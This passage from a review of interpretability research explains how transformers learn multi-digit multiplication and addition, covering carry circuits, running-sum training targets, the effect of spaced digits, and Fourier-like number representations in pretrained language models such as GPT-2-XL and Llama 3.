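The product of the two units digits is missing from the table. It affects the hundreds digit only through carries, and the researchers are unsure how the model gets it. A second-layer head may pick up one of the digits directly with a small attention weight.

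The same two-step pattern holds for all eight answer digits. Each forms a tree, with the answer digit at the root, the storage positions as branches and the operand digits as leaves. This fits the guess by Deng and colleagues that a model spreads the intermediate steps it has absorbed over the positions of the question. The accurate addition models that Quirke and colleagues studied similarly labelled columns while still processing the second number.

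However, the evidence for the tree is weaker than the evidence for the carry circuit in addition, because attention patterns show where a head gets its information but not what later layers do with it. A stronger test would replace one stored pair with a pair from another problem and check whether the answer changes by the right amount.

### Storing two digits in one vector

A first-layer head has to fit two digits into a single output. It does so by adding. Suppose the head gives a share α of its attention to the digit $a_i$ and the rest to $b_j$. Leaving aside information about position, its output is

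$$\alpha \, v(a_i) + (1 - \alpha) \, v(b_j)$$

where $v(d)$ is the fixed vector that this head produces for the digit d. If α is 0.8, the first digit selects one of ten widely spaced clusters, and the second digit selects one of ten points within the cluster. Both digits use the same ten vectors, so every cluster is a copy of the overall arrangement at a quarter of the size. Mathematicians call the result a Minkowski sum, the set of points obtained by adding every member of one set to every member of another. Bai and colleagues found these nested shapes when they plotted the heads' outputs.

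They describe the heads as representing products of digits, but adding vectors does not multiply the digits. The output for 3 and 5 identifies the pair, and a later part of the network has to turn the pair into 15. An MLP could do this, since it can respond to combinations of inputs, but they don't trace that step.

### Ten digits on a prism

The model also arranges the ten possible answer digits at the corners of a pentagonal prism. The researchers plotted the last residual stream, at the position where the model predicts the hundreds digit, along the three directions in which it varied most. One direction separated even digits from odd ones. The other two placed each group at the corners of a pentagon, with 0, 4, 8, 2, 6 around one and 5, 9, 3, 7, 1 around the other. The pentagons are parallel, with 0 facing 5, 4 facing 9 and so on.

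The prism's two pentagons separate even digits from odd ones, and a digit's corner gives its remainder after division by 5. Together these determine the digit. For example, 7 is odd and leaves a remainder of 2, so it sits on the odd pentagon, opposite 2 on the even one. The prism is a small example of Fourier features, which encode numbers periodically and also appear in large language models.

To measure the fit, Bai and colleagues approximated the model's values for the ten digits with six functions: a constant, an even–odd alternation, and a sine and cosine each for periods 5 and 10. These explained a median of 99% of the variance in the last residual stream, 95% in the output weights of the last MLP and 84% in the vectors that encode the digit tokens. Six functions fitted to ten random numbers would explain a little over half the variance on average, so the first two figures are strong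 evidence of periodic structure and the third is weaker evidence.

The model with ordinary training showed no obvious pattern at the same position, though it had eventually learned the hundreds digit. The prism is therefore probably not necessary for computing a column correctly.

### Training on the running sum directly

If ordinary training fails because the model never builds up the running sum, then making the running sum a target should help. Bai and colleagues attached a linear readout to each of two heads in the second layer and trained it to predict $t_k$ whenever the model was about to write column k. They added the error of these predictions to the usual loss:

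$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{2} \sum_{h=1}^{2} \frac{1}{8} \sum_{k=0}^{7} \left( z_{h,k} - t_k \right)^2$$

Here $z_{h,k}$ is the prediction from head h for column k, and λ sets the weight of the extra target. The same two-layer network now reached 99% accuracy without written steps. It learned columns 0, 1 and 7 first, as before, then columns 2, 3, 4 and 6, and column 5 last.

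This result shows that two layers are enough to multiply four-digit numbers, so the 1% score can't be explained by the model having too few layers. It also shows that gradient descent can find suitable weights when the running sum is among its targets. But the experiment can't show that ordinary training would ever learn to compute the running sum, or that the model trained with disappearing steps relies on it.

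The extra target also provides a lot of information, because the running sum determines both the answer digit and the next carry. Comparing it with another target, such as the column sum without the carry, would show how much of the benefit comes from the running sum in particular.

Like the model that learned from disappearing steps, the resulting model pairs up digits in a tree in its first layer. But one head in its second layer attends at once to all the operand digits that a column needs.

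### Products first, cascades last

In *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* (2024), Qiu, Li and colleagues trained one-layer models to multiply a five-digit number by a single digit. To see which parts of multiplication the models learned first, they grouped the training data by what each answer digit required and tracked the loss for each group.

The model first learned digits that need only a product without a carry. Next it learned products that produce a carry, together with the carry itself. The loss on digits that have to add an incoming carry stayed flat for a while and then fell. The model learned digits that both take in a carry and pass one on last, and their loss was by far the noisiest. The worst cases were cascades of carries, such as 47134 × 9 = 424206. Multiplying by 0 or 1 was easy throughout. The model learned the units digit and the leading digit before the rest, much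 like the four-digit models of Bai and colleagues.

Some of this order is unavoidable, because a model can't reliably add a carry before it can work one out. The curves also show only when a group of problems became easy, not when a component for it formed. Ablation gives better evidence about components. In a 2026 study, Qiu and colleagues averaged out each of the three heads in a one-layer model that wrote its answers units first. Removing one head raised the loss on basic products from almost zero to 5.6, while removing either of the others raised it to 0.6 or less. A second head mattered most for carries, and the third for carries that pass through a column.

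When the model wrote the leading digit first, its three heads attended to three neighbouring digits, so it could not follow a long cascade of carries. One-layer addition models have the same limit. When the model wrote the units digit first, one head attended mainly to answer digits it had already written, and accuracy with three heads rose from 89.8% to 99.3% in the 2024 experiments.

### Other ways past the failure

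Ordinary training has sometimes worked better than it did for Bai and colleagues. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained GPT-2 Small on answers alone and got 29% accuracy on four-digit multiplication, but only 1% on five-digit. They used 808,000 problems, ten times as many as Bai and colleagues. For comparison, they cite published results for MathGLM, a family of language models trained for arithmetic on a mixture of short and long problems. Those models also wrote no steps, and their accuracy on four-digit multiplication rose from 80% at 100 million parameters to 95% at 2 billion.

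Compared with a score of 1%, the 95% suggests that size and a better mix of training problems help a lot. Bai and colleagues instead cite it as a sign that scaling does not help, since even a model of that size is not perfectly accurate.

The 2024 study by Qiu and colleagues supports the same conclusion for five-digit multiplication, where their one-layer model got no answers right. Accuracy rose to 99.9% when they added layers, wrote the answers units first, and included extra easy problems in which only one digit of the multiplier varied and the others were 0. With only the first two changes, it was 8.7%.

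Their 2026 study reports 79.1% for depth alone, while the 2024 figure is 1.6%. The higher figure matches that of a 12-layer model in a 2024 comparison that seems to have included the easy problems, so it probably overstates the effect of depth.

### Is distance the obstacle?

Bai and colleagues attribute the failure to long-range dependencies. An answer digit depends on operand digits many tokens away, and they think ordinary training does not lead a transformer to use them. Their results only partly fit this explanation. Columns 6 and 7 both depend on all 16 digit products, while the other middle columns depend on fewer, yet the model learned column 7 among the first. This is probably because the model has already written column 6. That digit fixes the running sum of column 6 up to a multiple of ten, so a rough estimate of the product's size is enough to determine the carry into column 7.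 The model can't use this shortcut for the middle columns.

An experiment by Qiu and colleagues suggests that the number of products the model must add affects accuracy more than the distance between the digits. They gave a one-layer model five-digit multipliers in which only the units and ten-thousands digits could differ from 0, so the two rows of long multiplication overlapped only in columns 4 and 5. The model got those columns right 29% and 40% of the time, and every other column at least 85% of the time. When all the multiplier's digits could vary, accuracy in the middle columns fell to about 10%, the same as guessing.

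Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, goes further and rejects the diagnosis itself. Attention can connect any two positions in a single step, so Wei finds it odd to blame distance for a transformer's failure. In long multiplication on paper, each step also involves only neighbouring digits. Wei therefore argues that the long-range dependency comes from writing the problem as a line of symbols and processing it with a transformer, and that it disappears with a different layout and a different kind of network.

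Wei demonstrates this on binary numbers. The cell in row i and column j of a grid holds the product of bit i of one number and bit j of the other. At each step, values move one cell diagonally towards an edge, where contributions to the same place value end up in one cell. Each cell on the edge keeps the remainder after division by 2 and passes the carry to its neighbour. The edge holds partial running sums, which the process keeps reducing until only 0s and 1s are left.

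A neural cellular automaton, a small network that repeatedly applies one learned rule to every cell and its neighbours, learned this procedure with 321 parameters. It trained on numbers of two to six bits and made no errors in tests on numbers of up to 4,096 bits. Five other networks, including three kinds of transformer, learned to predict a single step perfectly but failed when they had to repeat it on grids larger than those they had trained on.

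This is good evidence that multiplication does not always need long-range dependencies, but it is much less informative about the models of Bai and colleagues. Wei's grid contains every digit product from the start, and training supplied the correct next state at every step. The network could also take thousands of steps on a long problem, while a two-layer transformer has two layers per answer digit. The transformers in Wei's comparison failed at repeating a rule on larger inputs, which differs from multiplying numbers of a fixed length. Wei accepts that transformers have enough capacity for fixed-length multiplication and that the dependencies are real for a transformer that processes a line of digits.

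The objection about distance has stronger support. Satariyan and colleagues trained small transformers on the same four-digit task without written steps, and accuracy rose from 1% to 89% when they put a space between the digits, which moves them further apart.

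## The carry as an angle in a multiplication model with spaced digits

Satariyan and colleagues used the same network design for both formats, with six layers, four attention heads per layer and 4.8 million parameters. Each network trained on one million multiplications, about twelve times as many as Bai and colleagues used, and produced its answers leading digit first. The researchers padded every number with zeros so that each column always had the same place. For example, 123 × 456 became 0123 × 0456 = 00056088. Random problems seldom have many carries, so they adjusted the mix to include plenty of problems with every number of carries from zero to seven.

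With a space between neighbouring digits, three runs that differed only in random seed got 89%, 80% and 78% of test answers right. The single run without spaces got 1%, even with twice as many training steps. One run is weak evidence, because training on multiplication can succeed or fail by chance, as it did for Deng and colleagues. But Bai and colleagues also got 1% without spaces, so chance probably doesn't explain the failure.

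The spaced models learned columns 0 and 7 of the answer first, then 1 and 6, then 2 and 5, and finally 3 and 4. Without spaces, the middle columns never improved. Satariyan and colleagues relate the learning order to the number of digit products in each column, which is one in column 0 and four in column 3. That can't explain why column 7 was learned early, since it has no products and consists entirely of carry. A more likely reason is that the first digits of the two operands usually determine the leading digit of the answer.

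### A position with no digit of its own

A transformer predicts each token from the position just before it. Without spaces, the position that holds the ten-thousands digit of the answer must also produce the thousands digit. With spaces, the digit's position only has to predict a space, and the space's position produces the next digit. Satariyan and colleagues call the space's position that next digit's prediction slot. They tentatively suggest that separators help by giving each digit a slot used only to predict it.

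Research on ordinary text gives the idea some support. In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) added an extra token after every token of text. Their language models made each prediction at the extra token, while later positions mostly read the original one. This lowered the prediction error at all five model sizes. In a control, the extra token did both jobs, so the model gained a step of computation without separating the two. The control achieved half of the improvement in the smallest model and about 70% in the largest. Both the extra step and the separation therefore seem to help with text, but their shares may differ for multiplication.

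The extra positions could be enough by themselves. London and Kanade (2025) proved in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* that adding filler tokens enlarges the set of functions that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute. Their two-layer transformers learned parity with filler tokens and appeared unable to learn it without them.

Satariyan and colleagues list experiments that would decide between these explanations, but did not run them. The experiments are putting spaces only in the answer or only in the operands, using a different filler token, and training several seeds per format with the same amount of computation. If spaces in the operands alone were enough, the free-slot explanation would be wrong, because the answer digits would have no slots of their own.

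Other changes of format also work. Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, trained a network of 124 million parameters from scratch on 300,000 problems of up to five digits per number. Spaces in their data only made each digit a separate token, so they created no extra positions. Accuracy on four-digit multiplication was 8% in the plain format, 73% with zero-padding, and 100% with padding and the answer written units first. The 73% run is the closest match to the run that scored 1%, since both used padding and wrote the leading digit first. The larger network and the many easy problems in its training data may explain the difference. A network can evidently learn the task without free slots, so the slots are at most one way of making it easier.

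A plain separator does not always help much, either. In *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021) trained T5, a pretrained language model, to add numbers in several notations. Underscores between the digits worked no better than splitting the number into digits, and the model failed completely on 15-digit numbers in both notations. Tokens that gave each digit's place value kept accuracy close to 100% at that length.

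### Carries around a ring

To find out what the prediction slots contain, Satariyan and colleagues recorded the residual stream of one spaced model after every layer. They plotted each slot's states along the directions in which the states varied most, and the states for each column's slot formed a separate ring-shaped cloud.

They then applied a diffusion map, which arranges points by which ones lie close together and therefore suits curved shapes. After the fourth layer, the states of the column 3 slot lay around the ring in order of their carry-in, so the angle on the ring indicates the carry. After the last layer, the ring was gone and the points clustered by the digit the model was about to write.

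Carry-ins in the data range from 0 to 30, and a group of problems fills only the part of the ring that its carries cover. In problems without carries, every slot has a carry-in of 0 and its states form a short arc. In problems with seven carries, the rings are nearly closed. The researchers attribute this to how many different carries a group contains, not to a change in the encoding. The slots for the lowest columns never form full rings because their carry-ins take few values. For instance, the carry into column 1 is at most 8.

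### How the matched patches work

The ring shows that the slot's state varies with the carry, but not that the model uses it. Satariyan and colleagues tested whether it does by patching between problems with matching column sums. Bai and colleagues had not tested whether the model uses their running sum.

They choose a column and two values of its carry-in, such as 10 for the destination problems and 5 for the source problems. For each destination problem they pick the source problem with the closest column sum, which is identical in 90 to 96% of cases. In column 3, these two problems would make a pair:

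| | Problem | Column sum | Carry-in | Running sum | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | 1654 × 1468 = 2,428,072 | 68 | 10 | 78 | 8 |
| Source | 8074 × 9074 = 73,263,476 | 68 | 5 | 73 | 3 |

They then patch from the source into the destination, one position and one layer at a time. The source has the same column sum but a carry-in 5 lower, so the digit should change from 8 to 3. The score is the share of destination problems whose digit changes to the value the source's carry implies. A patch at a position the model doesn't use leaves the 8 in place and scores close to zero.

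The prediction fails without matching. Patching in the average state of all the source problems, whose column sums varied, produced the expected digit only about 10% of the time, the same rate as random guessing among ten digits. With matched problems, patching produced it 85 to 95% of the time.

This comparison patches every layer for column 4, including the last, where a patch copies the source's answer whatever the mechanism. It shows that the measurement needs matching, but not where the model keeps the carry. It also changes two things at once, because the average state mixes column sums and differs from any single problem's state.

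### The results for column 3

Patches after the first or second layer had little effect on column 3, changing at most 11% of digits as predicted, and the small effects were spread over operand and answer positions. After the third layer, the effect was concentrated in the column's own prediction slot, where 46% of digits changed as predicted. This share rose to 67% after the fourth layer and 84% after the fifth, while every other position stayed near zero. After the fifth layer, one layer remained that could have overridden the patch.

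A further test checked whether the size of the change is right. If the carry-in falls by Δ, the digit should follow

$$d_{\text{after}} = (d_{\text{before}} - \Delta) \bmod 10$$

Satariyan and colleagues patched the slot after every layer except the last, using several values of Δ and two of the trained models. In column 3, the digit moved by the predicted amount in 95 to 100% of cases. The first test gave 84%, and the paper does not explain the difference. Some of it may arise because the first test compares the new digit with the correct one, while the second compares it with the model's own earlier digit.

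When a patch is meant to change the carry-in by 10, such as from 15 to 5, the last digit stays the same whether or not the patch works, so the test is uninformative. For the same reason, no patch of this kind can show whether the slot distinguishes a carry of 5 from a carry of 15, and the ring is the only evidence that it does.

The patches also replace the slot's entire state, a vector of 256 numbers, so they show that something in the slot determines the digit, but not that the angle does. A more direct test would be to move a state a few places around the ring, leave the rest of the vector unchanged, and check whether the digit changes to match.

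### Carry-in or running sum?

Matched pairs have the same ambiguity as the earlier sums 47 + 25 and 43 + 25. In the pair above, copying either the carry-in or the running sum turns the 8 into a 3. Satariyan and colleagues acknowledge this and note that pairs whose column sums differ modulo 10 would distinguish the carry-in from the running sum.

Changing one digit of the source gives such a pair. In 8074 × 7074 = 57,115,476, the carry into column 3 is still 5, but the column sum is 60 and the running sum is 65. If the slot holds the carry-in, patching from this problem into 1654 × 1468 should still produce a 3. If the slot holds the running sum or the finished digit, the result should be 5. The column sums of the two problems must not differ by a multiple of ten, or the two predictions would again be the same.

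After the fourth layer, the states on the ring are in order of carry-in, which suggests that the later layers use the carry-in. But those layers need not use the quantity that is easiest to see. Darade and Thorat (2026) demonstrate this on another arithmetic task in *Represented Is Not Computed*, where they trained transformers to report a chosen digit of a number written in another base, such as the second digit of 255 in base 16. The textbook formula divides the number by a power of the base, and a linear probe recovered this quotient almost perfectly at one position in the question.

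Darade and Thorat then patched what the answer positions read from that position, using sources that differed from the original problem in one respect at a time. When only the choice of digit differed, the model gave the source's answer in 99.8% of cases. When only the number or only the base differed, the answer never changed. The quotient depends on both the number and the base, so the answer positions were not using it, even though it was present at the position they read from. The same design for multiplication would include sources with the same carry-in as the original problem but a different column sum. If the slot supplies only the carry, patching from those sources should change nothing.

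### A detour for column 4

The other columns fit the account to varying degrees. In columns 1 and 7, patching the column's own slot reached its full effect, 78% and 100%, after two layers in all three models. Column 1 is easy because a single product determines its carry. In column 7 the column sum is always 0, so the carry-in, the running sum and the digit are the same number, and a patch that just copied the answer would also pass this test.

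Patching the column 4 slot had no effect on the column 4 digit through the fourth layer. After the third and fourth layers, patching the column 5 slot instead changed the column 4 digit as predicted in 36 to 39% of cases. After the fifth layer, patching the column 4 slot did so in only 15%.

The model writes from the left, so it produces column 5 before column 4. Column 5 depends on the carry out of column 4, which in turn depends on the carry into column 4. Satariyan and colleagues conclude that the model computes the carry into column 4 at the slot that predicts column 5, then passes it to the slot that predicts column 4. They report the same route for column 5, which suggests that a prediction slot sometimes also holds a carry for the next slot.

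The low scores show that neither slot controls the column 4 digit in most cases. The model may divide the carry between them or keep further copies elsewhere, and patching both slots together would help settle this. The researchers also have not identified the attention heads that would have to move the carry from one slot to the next.

### Errors of exactly one

The mistakes that remain after training are mostly in columns 3 and 4, and the wrong digit is almost always off by one. Satariyan and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the model has the carry wrong by one, which shifts the digit by one. Errors of this size are natural because each carry is computed by dividing by ten, so even if the carry into column 2 is wrong by as much as 9, the carry into column 3 is wrong by at most 1.

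The second explanation is that the mistake is in the digit itself. The model's vectors for the digits 0 to 9 lie on a circle in order of value, and it uses the same vectors to score the candidates for the next token. A state at a slightly wrong angle would therefore favour a neighbouring digit, even if the carry was right. A 9 can turn into a 0 under both explanations, so the wrong digits alone cannot tell us which is right. The state's position on the ring might, because a wrong carry should already put it one place out of position after the fourth layer.

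## How language models encode numbers as waves

The small models in the previous sections mostly read and wrote numbers one digit at a time. Llama 3 has a single token for every number from 0 to 999, so one vector has to encode both the last digit of 294 and its rough size. Pretrained models store much of this information as waves.

### Finding the waves

Every token has an embedding, the learned vector that the residual stream starts from. Stacking Llama 3's embeddings for 0 to 999 in order gives a table with 1,000 rows, in which each column shows how one coordinate changes as the number grows. The Fourier transform rewrites every column as a sum of sine and cosine waves. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, define it as

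$$F_\nu = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n \, e^{-2\pi i \nu n}$$

where $x_n$ is the embedding of the number n, N is 1,000 and ν is the number of cycles per step, so the wave repeats with period T = 1/ν. The squared length of $F_\nu$ is the wave's power, added up over all the columns. If the rows were in random order, the power would be spread fairly evenly over all the periods. In the right order, it has sharp spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10.

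Smaller spikes often appear at periods 2.5 and 3.3 as part of the same pattern. A function that repeats every ten numbers but isn't a perfect sine wave can also contain waves that fit two, three, four or five times into ten, with periods of 5, 3.3, 2.5 and 2.

A number's position on a wave of period T gives its remainder after division by T, so the waves of periods 2 and 5 together give its last digit, as in the prism that Bai and colleagues found.

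The wave of period 10 gives the last digit by itself, but the shorter waves make it easier to read. Suppose each wave adds a cosine to the logits of the candidate answers, with its peak at the correct number. The table shows how far the correct number's logit is then above the next one's.

| Period | Angle between neighbouring numbers | Lead over the next number, for a wave of height 1 |
|---|---|---|
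| 2 | 180° | 2 |
| 5 | 72° | 0.69 |
| 10 | 36° | 0.19 |
| 100 | 3.6° | 0.002 |

A wave of period 100 would need to be about a thousand times as high as a wave of period 2 to separate neighbouring numbers equally well. But short waves cannot distinguish 294 from 4 or 994. For that, the model needs waves with long periods or a linear direction, along which the activation rises steadily with the number. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found both in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Its activations contain a strong wave of period 100, and along the direction in which they vary most, they change almost linearly for numbers up to 99.

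### Size and remainders in a fine-tuned GPT-2-XL

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave the first detailed account of how a language model uses these waves to add, in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They fine-tuned (trained further) GPT-2-XL, a 2019 OpenAI model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93." Both numbers were at most 260, so every answer was a single token. The fine-tuned model answered 99.7% of unseen questions correctly.

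Applying the model's final scoring step to the residual stream after each layer, a technique called the logit lens, showed how the answer forms. Between layers 20 and 30, the top-scoring number was seldom right but often within 10 of the answer. Scoring each component's output separately showed what it contributed. For 15 + 93 = 108, the MLP in layer 33 raised the logits of all even numbers, and the attention heads in layer 40 raised those of numbers with the same remainder as 108 when divided by 5 and 10. Other components, mostly MLPs, raised the logits of numbers close to 108.

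Zhou and colleagues then filtered the waves out of the components' contributions to the logits. They classed waves with periods above about 10.4 as long, so the period-10 wave counts as short. The table gives the model's accuracy after each removal.

| Components filtered | Long waves removed | Short waves removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs only | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

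Without the long waves in the MLPs, the model's answers were off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100 but had the right last digit. Without the short waves in attention, all the errors were smaller than 6. Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer and attention mainly supplies its remainders.

Removing the short waves from the MLPs alone lowers accuracy by less than two percentage points. But when they have already been removed from attention, removing them from the MLPs too lowers accuracy from 78% to 27%. The MLPs therefore also supply remainders, though attention can largely compensate when theirs are removed.

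Pretraining seems to be the source of the waves. GPT-2-XL trained from random weights on the same 27,400 questions developed no spikes and reached 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were never off by more than 2. The much smaller GPT-2 Small reached only 54.0% from random weights. With frozen pretrained number embeddings and all its other weights randomised before training, it reached 100% with each of five random seeds. This is good evidence that the pretrained embeddings hold something useful for addition, but it doesn't show that the waves are responsible, because pretrained embeddings differ from random ones in many other ways. Filtering the short waves out of the embeddings before training would have been a more direct test.

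### What holds without fine-tuning

The wave pattern also appears in models that were not fine-tuned on arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues found it in GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2 when the prompt contained four solved examples. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families and found the same 63 strongest frequencies in the number embeddings of all eight. They chose 63 because it was the largest count with perfect agreement, so the exact figure is not important, but the models agreed much less on the embeddings of other tokens.

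They also dispute that the model refines its answer gradually. Probes with sine waves built into them could read the sum accurately from early on, where the logit lens shows only a rough estimate. The logit lens can miss an answer that isn't in the form the final scoring step uses.

Later work gives less support to the split between MLPs and attention. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that MLPs contribute most to the answer's logit, while attention heads mostly move the two operands to the last position. In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Feucht, Haklay and colleagues traced the remainders in Llama 3.1 8B to the MLP in layer 18. Within that MLP, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, form separate groups for periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron's activation rises and falls with the sum at its group's period, and the neuron's output goes into the directions that encode that period.

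Removing these 28 neurons lowered accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in the layer instead left it at 86%. Two of the 28 deal only with whether the sum is odd or even, and removing them shifted probability from the correct answer to its neighbours, as the argument about short waves predicts. The two accounts can partly be reconciled, because Zhou and colleagues measured which components write remainders to the output, and an attention head can pass on a remainder that an MLP computed earlier.

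The same neurons also handle calendar questions. To find the month six months after August, Llama first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues patched the relevant part of the activations from month questions into ordinary additions, and in over 60% of cases the model answered with the predicted sum or with that sum plus 100. The waves in layer 18 had periods of 2, 5 and 10, even though months repeat every 12.

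The researchers also trained probes on addition alone and used them to set the waves to a different sum. The model's answers to month, weekday and hour questions shifted accordingly, which is strong evidence that the waves affect the answer. But the researchers had to make the waves ten times larger than normal, so later layers probably also rely on something else.

### A circle for each digit

Levy and Geva (2024) began *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* by examining the errors that models make. They gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 sums of seven numbers, and most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors affected only one digit, often not the units. If the correct answer is 833, such a model is more likely to write 633 or 823 than 834. Zhou and colleagues saw a similar pattern in two-number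 sums, where every error by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was a multiple of 10.

Levy and Geva also tested how well the model could pick the larger of two numbers that differed in a single digit. It was right 94% of the time when the units differed, 97% for the tens and 92% for the hundreds. If the model compared the numbers by size, it should have been most accurate by far on the hundreds.

They then trained probes to read each digit from the residual stream as an angle. For a digit d in base b, the probe has to produce the point

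$$\left( \cos \frac{2\pi d}{b},\ \sin \frac{2\pi d}{b} \right)$$

from two directions in the activations, and the angle of its output gives the predicted digit. They trained on 1,800 numbers up to 2,000 and tested on the other 200. In base 10, the probes got every digit of a number right 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers. In most other bases the figure was 20% or less. Mistral's single-digit tokens might favour such a code, but the probes did almost as well on Llama.

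A probe that placed all 2,000 values around a single circle recovered the number less than 1% of the time. Levy and Geva conclude that models store a number's digits and not its value. But neighbouring values on that circle are only 0.18° apart, so the probe may have failed simply because one very long wave is hard to read. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, used a probe that combines many waves. It recovered a number's exact value from its embedding almost perfectly in most of the models tested. Each number has only one embedding, so the probe had to identify numbers it had never seen in training. Its accuracy on shuffled embeddings was zero.

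The digit probes also can't show that the model keeps separate digits, because a probe could get the tens digit from a smooth wave of period 100. The wave's angle moves a little with every number, while the tens digit stays at 4 from 40 to 49 and then jumps to 5. The probe could round the angle to get the digit, with an offset so that the forties centre on 4. Its errors could distinguish the two codes, because rounding would fail mostly for numbers ending in 0 or 9.

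To test whether the model uses the circles, Levy and Geva gave Llama prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and rotated one digit's circle by half a turn in layer 3. This should add 5 to the digit, modulo 10, so rotating the tens digit should turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10 to 15% of cases, and in about half of all cases it was off by less than one step of the changed digit (10 for the tens digit). Changing the number along a straight line instead worked less than 1% of the time. Llama evidently uses the circles, but most of the interventions missed the exact target, so it may also hold the number in other forms.

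Accurate addition does not require waves in the embeddings. OLMo 2 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has number embeddings with little wave structure, and Kadlčík and colleagues' probe did poorly on them. Yet the model got 0.05% of additions below 1,000 wrong, fewer than any of the smaller OLMo 2 and Llama 3 models the researchers tested.

### A spike without a readable remainder

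Fu and colleagues, including all the researchers behind the 2024 GPT-2-XL study, then asked whether a spike at period 10 means a model has learned last digits. They trained several networks of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text. One was a transformer and another was an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time and updates a memory. Both developed spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10.

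A list of how often each number occurs in the training text, with no model involved, also produced spikes, presumably because people write round numbers more often. A spike may therefore reflect only how common each number is.

The researchers next trained a linear probe to predict a number's remainder from its embedding. They scored it with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect prediction. For remainders after division by 10, the probe scored 85 on the transformer's embeddings and about 0 on the LSTM's, although the LSTM's wave at period 10 was stronger.

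When numbers are grouped by last digit, the between-class spread measures how far apart the ten groups' average embeddings are, and the within-class spread measures how much the embeddings in each group differ from their average. Fu and colleagues prove that the total power of the waves with period 10 and its fractions equals the between-class spread multiplied by the number of embeddings. Without that power, the averages coincide, so a linear probe has no difference between them to use. But the power doesn't depend on the within-class spread, and if that spread is large, the groups overlap even when the power is high.

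A simplified version of the example in their proof shows this. Suppose the embedding of n is a single value,

$$x_n = (n \bmod 10) + B \lfloor n/10 \rfloor$$

With B = 0.01, 294 becomes 4.29 and all numbers ending in 4 fall between 4 and 5, so a linear probe can read the last digit perfectly. With B = 6, 286 and 290 both become 174, and numbers with different last digits are mixed together along the whole line. The wave of period 10 has the same power in both cases, and even with B = 6 it is almost three times as strong as waves of neighbouring periods.

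Real embeddings have many dimensions, so a probe can look for a direction v in which the groups separate well. The best available ratio is

$$\lambda = \max_v \frac{v^\top S_B \, v}{v^\top S_W \, v}$$

where the matrices $S_B$ and $S_W$ hold the between-class and within-class spread in every direction. The LSTM's ratio was about a hundred times smaller than the transformer's. Its within-class spread was very uneven across directions, and it was large where the last-digit signal lay. Adding residual connections, which let each layer add to its input instead of replacing it, raised the LSTM's score from about 0 to 39.

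This weakens any claim based on a spectrum alone, including the 2024 comparison of embeddings across models. The filtering experiments on GPT-2-XL are less affected, because they measured the effect on the model's answers. Fu and colleagues also ran their probe on eight pretrained models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion. The probe scored above 98 on every model for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. For remainders after division by 7, it scored at or near chance on seven of the eight models, but 84 on DeepSeek-V3.

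### Training that makes remainders readable

To find out which parts of the training text matter, Fu and colleagues altered the text or limited what the transformer could see. The spikes remained after every change, but some changes lowered the probe's score.

| Training condition | κ for the remainder after division by 10 |
|---|---|
| Unchanged text | 85 |
| At most eight numbers visible to one another | 77 |
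| Context of 64 tokens | 72 |
| No number visible to any other | 45 |
| Context of two tokens | 41 |
| Numbers replaced by a run of numbers from other documents | 29 |
| Each number replaced at random, keeping overall frequencies | about 0 |

The model evidently learns remainders both from the words around a number and from other numbers nearby, and neither source alone is enough for the full score. The score also depended on the kind of network and the optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights. Two newer alternatives to the transformer, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, scored between 70 and 80, and the transformer's score fell to 72 with a different optimizer.

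Training on arithmetic can also produce readable remainders, depending on the tokenizer. The researchers trained transformers from random weights on six-digit addition. The probe could read the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 when the tokenizer split numbers into groups of three digits, but not when most numbers were single tokens.

Their explanation is that a three-digit token works like one column of school addition in base 1,000. The model has to add two tokens and a carry of 0 or 1, then take the remainder after dividing by 1,000. If the whole answer fits in one token, the model doesn't have to take a remainder and can learn the sums in other ways.

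The periods also depend on the number base. Training on addition in base 15 produced readable remainders for division by 3, 5 and 15, but training in base 16 produced none, and the spikes fell at arbitrary periods. Fu and colleagues point out that 10 and 15 are each the product of two different primes, so a model can split a digit into two smaller remainders, which it can't do in base 16 because 16 is a power of 2. Three bases are limited evidence for this rule, and a base such as 9 or 14 would test it further.

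## The bag of heuristics in pretrained language models

The waves that a language model uses to store numbers don't explain how it subtracts 68 from 226 to get 158. Nikankin and colleagues looked for an explanation in individual neurons. They studied four pretrained models, Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, none of which had extra training on arithmetic. Pythia's developers published copies of the model saved throughout its training. The researchers concluded that answers come from many neurons, each of which follows a narrow rule, such as "the result is between 150 and 180", and raises the logits of numbers that fit the rule.

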